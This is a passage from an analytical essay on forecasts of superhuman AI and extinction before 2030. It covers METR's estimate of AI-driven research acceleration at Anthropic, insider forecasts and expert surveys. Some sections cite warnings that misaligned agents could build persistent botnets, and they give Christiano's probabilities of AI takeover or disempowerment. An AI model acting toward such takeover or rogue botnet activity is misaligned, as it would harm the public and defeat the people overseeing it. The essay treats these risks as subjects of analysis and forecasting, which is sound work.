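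The revisions also had different causes. In April and November 2026 the group responded to new facts about AI. The two revisions in 2025 came more from changes to the forecasting models, and the bug alone accounted for nine months. Nothing in the world had changed to justify that shift, so it gives a fair idea of how much error might remain in the current dates. Outsiders know about these causes because the group published its code, its mistakes and its reasons, and it deserves credit for doing so.

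The revisions show that the people making these forecasts respond to evidence, but that their models can't fix a date to within a year, and possibly not to within two. The models are still useful for deciding whether superhuman AI researchers before 2030 are a serious possibility, since even FutureSearch's forecasters gave the superhuman coder a real chance of arriving early. The imprecision is a much bigger problem for estimating the chance of extinction before 2030. In the invented example used earlier, delaying every arrival by one year cut the extinction figure by two thirds. Kokotajlo's actual median for an automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026.

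## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research inside the laboratories

Most forecasts of superhuman agents before 2030 assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict many years of progress in a matter of months once AI agents automate the research. Without this speedup, the slower trends in the length of tasks AI can complete reach a one-year time horizon at the end of 2029 or later, which leaves no time for further progress before 2030. Measuring how much AI already helps therefore tests the assumption that the early dates depend on most.

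Outsiders can't easily measure how much AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories, because the evidence is in the companies' own records. METR examined many of Anthropic's records and published its results on 5 November 2026. Ramez Naam, a critic of the early forecasts, uses data OpenAI has released about its own research to argue for a much slower pace.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz report that the staff held around fifteen interviews and examined training data, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and the company's estimates of its algorithmic progress. They also saw benchmark scores for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October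 but had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR codenamed them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

METR estimated the 1.9-fold acceleration by comparing how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as many points in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, according to METR's statement in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

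Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

| Estimate | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
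| Anthropic's index, its own models since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with every developer's models included | 1.4 |
| METR staff's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. It thought that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that other factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, a total speedup of 1.9 times means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project used that figure when it brought its forecasts forward in November.

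The 80% is a judgement and METR calls it very uncertain. Nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI to see what happens.

### Why a twelvefold boost for staff isn't a twelvefold boost for the company

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

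Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had answered with little effort. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate the help they get from AI.

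Even if the employees are right, the company as a whole may be moving only twice as fast. Suppose improving a model takes 100 days of work, and AI makes 55 of those days go 12 times as fast but can't help with the other 45. The job now takes about 50 days, half as long as before. If the AI became infinitely fast at its part, the job would still take 45 days, and the total speed-up would only rise to about 2.2 times. Those 45 days might be spent waiting for experiments to run or deciding which experiments should get the computing power.

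Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the same quantity from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output.

In one common type of model, research output rises with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With a share of one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But Kwa's calculation holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold and research output only doubles. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. If experiments had to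 wait for computers, doubling each researcher's output would speed up the company by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly works as their assistant. They saw "signs of life", but said it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The measured speed-up therefore shows that research can accelerate a good deal before anything like a superhuman AI researcher exists. In February, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

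### How far the estimate could be off

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed evidence includes measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

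Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That worry is reasonable if the findings are true, but readers still have only METR's judgement and one benchmark index to rely on.

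METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free in the study. Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses that METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cause it to lose access to companies in future. None of this is a strong reason to expect the figure to err in a particular direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress, but a high figure also draws attention to the dangers.

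A more serious problem is that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can apply reinforcement learning directly to such tasks, so a model's scores may rise faster than its usefulness. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it checked whether progress had sped up earlier, around the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. It stayed linear on the fourth, which used programming problems and allowed the model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their training at that setting, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change.

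METR's twofold estimate also depends on its baseline, which is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eleven months into that nineteen-month period. If progress was 1.5 times as fast in the last eight months as in the first eleven, the average for the whole period would be about 1.2 times the early pace, and twice that average would be only 1.6 times the pace Anthropic had already reached by the autumn of 2025. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

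The lower result for all developers, 1.4, may come from the same problem. METR suggests the results differ either because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Understated figures would mean the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9, while a difference in tuning could make other companies' scores a poor guide to what Anthropic achieved.

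There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. Some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real effects grew. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's published document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after adding models that the company had not released. The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it gives much weaker support for a figure of two rather than one and a half.

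### Anthropic's threshold and its automation index

The difference between a 1.5-fold and a twofold speedup matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, roughly two years of progress in one. The published policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was too high rather than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development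 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report had understated the acceleration.

Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's official position is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

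The available measurements cannot settle whether Anthropic is above or below the twofold acceleration threshold. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true figure is above two is around 40%. If the threshold covers only the acceleration that AI causes, METR's central figures give 1.7 or 1.8, below the threshold. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

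Whether the number is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to a forecast of extinction before 2030. Crossing the threshold would mean that dangerous capabilities might arrive faster than safety work can keep up, not that a model could take over.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The company said in September that this share, as rated by its own models, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year.

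Six months of data allow very different extrapolations. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 90% in late 2027, close to Todd's date. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow as they spread, the same two figures give 90% in about February 2027. The share could also stall well short of 90%, because Claude will have taken the easiest work first. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

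### Slow growth on OpenAI's real tasks

Naam thinks benchmarks have misled the forecasters. Benchmark makers need tasks with a clear right answer to score an AI automatically, so they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. He prefers data on how AI performs in the work of OpenAI and Google. He finds that this work is much messier and that AI manages only far shorter tasks in it.

Naam's most important evidence is the slow growth he found on OpenAI's real tasks between June and October 2026. With a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon should have doubled in that period, so the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is widening. If benchmarks overstated the length of task that AI can handle by a constant factor, the forecasts would come true after a fixed delay, but no fixed delay will correct them if the gap keeps widening.

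OpenAI's other figures are also less dramatic than Anthropic's. It reports a 46% success rate on real tasks of two to four hours and only a small overall acceleration. OpenAI still says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, especially when new models come out at irregular intervals. The tasks may also have changed, because employees probably give agents harder work or vaguer instructions as the agents improve. The success rate can then stay flat while the agents get better. Naam's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had held the difficulty constant, as a benchmark does by keeping its tasks fixed.

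Another reply is that AI doesn't need to succeed at long tasks to speed up research. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time. A researcher spends 15 minutes checking the result and, if the agent has failed, does the whole task by hand. The task then takes the researcher about 1.9 hours on average, which is 1.6 times as fast, and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. AI assistance could therefore speed up research a lot even if agents' time horizons are only a few hours.

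This reply supports METR's finding more than it supports the forecasts that build on it. A superhuman AI researcher has to run projects that last months, and an assistant that fails at half of all three-hour tasks is far from being able to do that. If Naam is right about the growth rate, AI could keep speeding up researchers for years without replacing them.

Mowshowitz quotes a different response from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with vastly more computing power than the public can. That explains why outsiders might underestimate progress, but it doesn't answer Naam, whose data come from inside the companies.

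The disagreement arises partly because the evidence comes from different companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because, he writes, it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR did not publish comparable figures for real research tasks at Anthropic, and it regards the link between its benchmark results and wider ability as uncertain. Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than OpenAI does, and its earlier progress may also have been slower. A full year of data on real tasks at Anthropic would do more to resolve the disagreement than another benchmark.

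### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

The most alarming forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. A company that doubles its pace and stays there does not have such a loop, because its progress is faster but still steady.

Whether this happens depends on two effects that work against each other. Every improvement makes the AI more useful for research, which shortens the next round. It also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find, which lengthens the next round. In symbols:

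Time for the next round = time for this round × (growth in difficulty / growth in research speed)

Suppose the first round takes six months and each improvement makes the next one 1.3 times as hard to find. If each improvement also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the second round takes 5.2 months, the third takes 4.5, and five rounds take 23 months. If each improvement makes research only 1.2 times as fast, every round takes about 8% longer than the last, and five rounds take 35 months. AI speeds up AI research in both cases, but in the second, progress slows unless people keep adding chips and staff.

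AI companies have increased their computing power and research staff enormously for years, which suggests that steady progress needs growing inputs and that ideas get harder to find. METR had therefore expected that progress would speed up markedly only if some other input increased notably. AI labour now seems to be that input. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of whether AI labour at Anthropic is growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, because the company redacted the relevant evidence.

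In the earlier example, AI left 45 days of work untouched, so moving from a twelvefold boost on the rest to an infinite one raised the total speed-up by only a tenth. As long as people and machines still do that work, better AI adds very little to research speed, and each round would probably take longer. The loop could start to sustain itself once AI also takes over the 45 days, for example by choosing experiments well enough that the company needs fewer of them. Autonomous contributions to the core of model training would therefore be much more worrying evidence than another rise in how much code AI writes.

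METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would become a major bottleneck in the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz takes the finding as support for his view that, on a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. The finding fits that view, but it also fits progress merely continuing at twice the old pace.

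### What a twofold speed-up means for arrival before 2030

The 37 months to the end of 2029 would bring about three years' worth of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and about six years' worth at twice that pace.

Forecasters disagree about how much progress is still needed, so the table shows when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive if it were three, five or ten years away at the old pace. In one row, the speed-up falls steadily from 2 to 1 during the first year and stays there. In another, it doubles every year, from 2 now to 4 at the end of 2027. These paths are illustrative, and the table assumes that the speed-up applies to everything such a researcher would need.

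| Speed-up from December 2026 | Three years away at the old pace | Five years away | Ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 2029 | December 2031 | December 2036 |
| Fades from 2 to 1 within a year | June 2029 | June 2031 | June 2036 |
| Holds at 1.3 | March 2029 | October 2030 | August 2034 |
| Holds at 2 | June 2028 | June 2029 | December 2031 |
| Grows from 2, doubling every year | December 2027 | May 2028 | January 2029 |

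Under the fast assumptions used earlier, extinction before 2030 requires a superhuman AI researcher by about September 2028. A lasting twofold speed-up meets that date only if the researcher is three years away at the old pace. If the researcher is five years away, the speed-up brings the arrival forward by two and a half years, to mid-2029, which is about nine months too late. A temporary speed-up does not meet the date in any column.

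Growth in the speed-up changes the forecast most for people who think superhuman AI is far off. Someone who believed in December 2026 that it needed ten more years of ordinary progress would expect it after 2030 if the speed-up stayed at a factor of two, but in January 2029 if the speed-up doubled every year. METR's study measured the speed-up with a wide margin of error, and it has only a few months of data from unreleased models on whether the speed-up is still growing.

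The table probably overstates the effect on abilities that are hard to test. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but a superhuman AI researcher also needs judgement about which questions to pursue. If that judgement improves at 1.3 times the old pace while everything else improves at twice the old pace, judgement will be the bottleneck, and a researcher that was five years away at the old pace would arrive in October 2030.

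## What laboratory leaders and other insiders say

AI companies keep most of the evidence about their progress private, but some of the people who have seen it say publicly what they expect. Nearly all the dates they give are for when AI might reach some capability or take over. Few have given a probability of extinction by a particular date, and none of the people below has given one for the end of 2029.

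### Dates from company leaders

Amodei made his forecast in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his in a newsletter, and The Decoder reported it in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a company goal in a livestream. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his forecast to the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Musk posted his on X. The catastrophe figures for Amodei and Musk are the undated ones that Axios collected.

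| Who | When | Milestone | Probability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years | 90% | 10% to 25%, no year |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that trains a stronger successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None with this forecast |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A goal, with no probability | None with this forecast |
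| Demis Hassabis | July 2025 | AGI by 2030 | 50% | Above zero, but no number |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | "Probably" | About 20%, no year |

Clark's forecast is the easiest to compare with the deadlines worked out earlier. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he gives a 30% chance of arrival during 2028 alone. If that 30% is spread evenly over the year, the chance of arrival by September 2028 is about 50%. Even with fast progress afterwards, a superhuman AI researcher would have to arrive by roughly then to leave time for extinction before 2030.

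But Clark's milestone may be easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher would be to build. He thinks most AI research is unglamorous engineering, such as scaling up, debugging and adjusting settings, and that AI is already good at it. An AI that could do only this work might train a somewhat better successor without the judgement of the best researchers. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, expects AI to take over junior research work but not research taste, or the ability to plan a coherent long-term programme. If he is right, AI could reach Clark's milestone on time, but the next steps could still take years.

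Clark gave no probability of catastrophe, but he explained why the loop worries him. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and the errors accumulate, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations of AI and about 60% after 500. These figures hold only if nobody corrects the errors. The damage also takes many generations to become large, and it is unclear how many there would be before 2030.

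Amodei's 90% is for arrival by February 2036. If the "geniuses" had the same chance of arriving in each year that they had not yet arrived, the chance of arrival before 2030 would be about 59%. He also said that they might arrive within a few years, possibly even in 2026, so he may put the chance higher.

Amodei has warned of a different, nearer disaster, which almost everyone would survive. In September he said that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could set up persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

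Amodei (2026) dislikes the idea of a fixed probability of doom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* compares it to rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is a good reason to state the conditions on a forecast, but forecasting is still possible because a forecaster can also estimate which choices people will make.

The Portuguese newspaper article *Se a IA tem uma hipótese em cinco de nos destruir* (Diário de Notícias) gives the period for Hinton's 10% to 20% as the next thirty years. Spread evenly, that would put only one or two percentage points in the next three years. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies a faster pace, although Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

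### Christiano's warning is about takeover

Christiano made the most alarming near-term statements. When Patel asked him whether he meant a risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next six to twelve months, he answered, "That's right," but he did not say that humanity would be extinct by then.

In the first of his November lectures, Christiano compared anyone resisting an AI takeover to a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition, but allows that people might survive.

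His probabilities cover different events and rest on different conditions. The table combines the interview with the lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin published.

| Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | About 1 in 3 | Nobody slows down |
| Takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
| Takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, without precautions that slow progress much |
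| Takeover | Three years | "High risk", with no number | None stated |
| Takeover | No deadline | About a coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

The three-year period ends in November 2029, just before the 2030 cutoff. Christiano gave his coin-flip estimate without a deadline and hopes the real probability is much lower, so it would be wrong to apply it to this period. He also said that he has no quantitative model behind any of this and that any number is a subjective opinion.

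The 10% figure is also imprecise. A risk of 4% would also be "more like" 10% than 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

Even so, the first and third rows together imply that Christiano expects some takeovers to come very quickly. If takeover within a year requires superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence is one in three, a takeover risk above 10% means that takeover follows within the same year in more than 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepted his forecast of superintelligence but thought that AI would need two years to gain power would see almost no risk of takeover in the next year.

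### Irving and Coxon

Geoffrey Irving is more explicit about extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. Irving has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years, roughly 2028 to 2036, to settle the outcome. That range better describes when the outcome would become irreversible than when people would die, which could be later. He gives no year for extinction, so his 50% estimate is compatible with a small risk before 2030.

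Irving says his 50% estimate is not precise, and that he chose it partly because several basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved. That explains why he is far from certain either way, but it doesn't clearly explain why he chose 50% and not 15%, since extinction still requires every step to go wrong.

In his resignation thread, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon predicts that AI will "soon" be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He reports what the people building AI believe about extinction by the end of the decade. He also says that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private.

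Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe is best supported for Anthropic, where Hubinger confirmed it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. Yet he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which Stanciuc (2026) reported near the top of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

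### Patel's revised forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel does not work for an AI company, but he interviews many people who do.

Patel changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. In about three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI research suits these systems even better. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a training method works, and AI can find methods that work by trying many ideas and combining techniques from neighbouring fields.

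Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so it might not need them to improve AI a great deal either.

The reply is strong, but a method for training AI is harder to check than a proof. Software can verify a formal proof with little computing power, whereas testing a training idea may take an expensive experiment, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Christiano also accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, though he points out that it attracts far more investment, according to BetaKit. Progress in mathematics is therefore probably an optimistic guide to how fast AI research will advance.

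Patel's change of mind deserves some extra weight because he had publicly argued against his new position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls spending a year and a half arguing that the models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do.

### Access, hype and selection

Insiders have used models that the public has not, which gives them a real advantage, but it may amount to only a few months. Anthropic's staff, for example, knew in the summer about progress that outsiders learned of from METR's report in November. Such a lead helps a lot with a forecast for early 2027 but much less with one for 2029.

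Their expertise also covers only part of the question. Training models gives someone good evidence about how fast capabilities are growing, and perhaps about how often models misbehave, but little about how governments would respond to a takeover attempt or whether a disease could reach everyone. Ball complains that journalists rarely examine this because they assume that the people making the technology "know best". He blames the industry for cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He may be right about why the warnings got so much attention, but that isn't evidence about whether they are true.

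The usual argument is that companies exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. Anthropic and xAI both have an interest in making AI sound powerful. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft documents for a share offering, and xAI has raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Hype explains forecasts of superhuman AI better than it explains forecasts of extinction. A company may raise its value by telling investors that its product will outperform every expert, but adding that the product might kill them invites regulation and lawsuits. In January, Amodei warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Eight months later he was calling for slower improvements in AI, which is even harder to explain as hype.

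Self-interest could still play a part. A slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt the leading company less than rivals trying to catch up, and new rules could keep small competitors out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that benefit itself. Altman and Musk also endorsed slower progress, but in brief posts that required almost no sacrifice from them. The call to slow down makes hype alone a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't prove that the leaders are disinterested.

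There is less reason to doubt Coxon's sincerity. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he criticised both of his former employers. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, which someone trying to make the story as damaging as possible would have left out. However, he could be sincere and still be wrong, and he did gain a huge audience.

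Selection is a bigger problem than dishonesty. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and those who are frightened of it are more likely to make public statements. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, of whom 40 expect extinction this decade. If 10% of those 40 and 0.5% of the others speak out, they will make about four alarmed statements and ten calmer ones. Nearly 30% of the public statements would be alarmed, although only 2% of the researchers are. If Coxon is right that senior staff hide their fears, that creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is larger.

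Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggests a subtler bias. Top researchers often tell him that AI will be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they are impressed by how fast models are improving at engineering, which they see every day, and infer too much from this about the rest of research.

Many of these people are also responding to the same evidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano naming two large recent updates, AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's report on Anthropic. Patel relies heavily on both, and the METR report also moved the AI Futures Project's dates, so these three forecasts are far from independent.

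### Predictions that have come due

Several insiders made predictions that we can now check.

- *AI would write 90% of code within three to six months (Amodei, March 2025).* This was wrong for the industry. Amodei says it came true inside Anthropic and that people read too much into it, but Mowshowitz calls the prediction "clearly wrong".
- *AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 (Musk, March 2024).* This was also wrong on any ordinary reading. It came from the same post as his forecast for 2029 in the table.
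- *Systems that can figure out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026 (Altman, June 2025).* This looks right, at least in mathematics, given the results that changed Patel's mind.
- *OpenAI would have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 (Altman and Pachocki, October 2025).* OpenAI announced that month that it had succeeded. But it defined the goal and did the measuring, so this is a weaker success than Altman's.

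Unlike Amodei and Musk, who overestimated the pace of AI progress, Christiano underestimated it. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He now gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. He says the most obvious error in his predictions is that AI moved much faster than he anticipated.

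The insiders have mostly been right that AI would keep improving quickly, but less accurate about exact dates and how soon its effects would spread beyond their own companies. Hanania draws a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who said AI would improve very fast have been correct, but that the economic growth and job losses that were supposed to follow are hard to find. The lack of visible economic effects is a fair reason to doubt forecasts of wide economic change, but it is less reassuring about a danger that could develop inside one company's data centres.

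Amodei says that AI has advanced at roughly the pace he expected, give or take a year or two, except in coding, where it has gone faster. With 2030 about three years away, an error of a year or two can determine whether extinction before then is possible, though the same accuracy would be impressive in a long-range forecast.

### What the sceptics predict

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He told Axios that any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If he is right about language models, superhuman agents will arrive before 2030 only if someone develops a different kind of AI and scales it up within three years.

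At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is to make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery with little human help. If Marcus loses, the case for expecting superhuman agents before 2030 will be much stronger.

Lambert is sceptical about a later stage of the process. He fully expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips together, which would make experiments much easier. But he doubts this will make the resulting models dramatically different in kind. Someone with his view could expect the automated coder early and still think superintelligence before 2030 unlikely.

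The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, puts that chance above 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Neither man considers the difference huge. If they agreed about everything else, Erdil's estimate of the chance of extinction before 2030 would be at most about two fifths of Kokotajlo's. But they also disagree about how well such AI would treat people, and that could easily matter more. If one of them thought it had a 50% chance of killing everyone and the other thought 5%, their extinction estimates would differ by a further factor of ten.

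## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms on arrival dates

Surveys put the same questions to everyone on a list, so they are less prone to selection bias than insiders' public statements, though people can still decline to answer. Forecasting platforms publish the median of predictions that anyone can submit. The dates from both are mostly later than those given by company leaders or the AI Futures Project, in some cases decades later.

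### Researchers who publish on AI

AI Impacts, a small research project under Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals four times. Its main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is essential, such as serving on a jury. AI Impacts asks when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents are instead asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

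| Round | Researchers | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey results and compares them with the earlier rounds. The dates for the latest round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that round, and about 10% of the recipients replied. It published the results only in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. When the researchers answered, the newest model was o1, with a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looks for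 participants.

The forecasts put a fair amount of probability on years well before their 50% dates. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) puts the 20% point of the same curve at 2031, so the chance before 2030 was about one in six. Portfolio gives no such figure for the 2024 round. If the curve kept its shape and shrank to fit the new 50% date, the chance before 2030 would be about 18%. For occupations, the 2023 forecast did not reach 10% until 2037.

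### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how likely a milestone is by certain years, and the other half by which year it will reach a certain probability. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away.

The way AI Impacts put the question also changed the forecasts for the early years, though nothing else differed. The median answer from people asked for a year was that HLMI would reach a 10% chance within five years, by autumn 2028, while the median answer from those asked for a probability was a 10% chance within ten years, by autumn 2033. The first date falls before the 2030 deadline and the second well after it.

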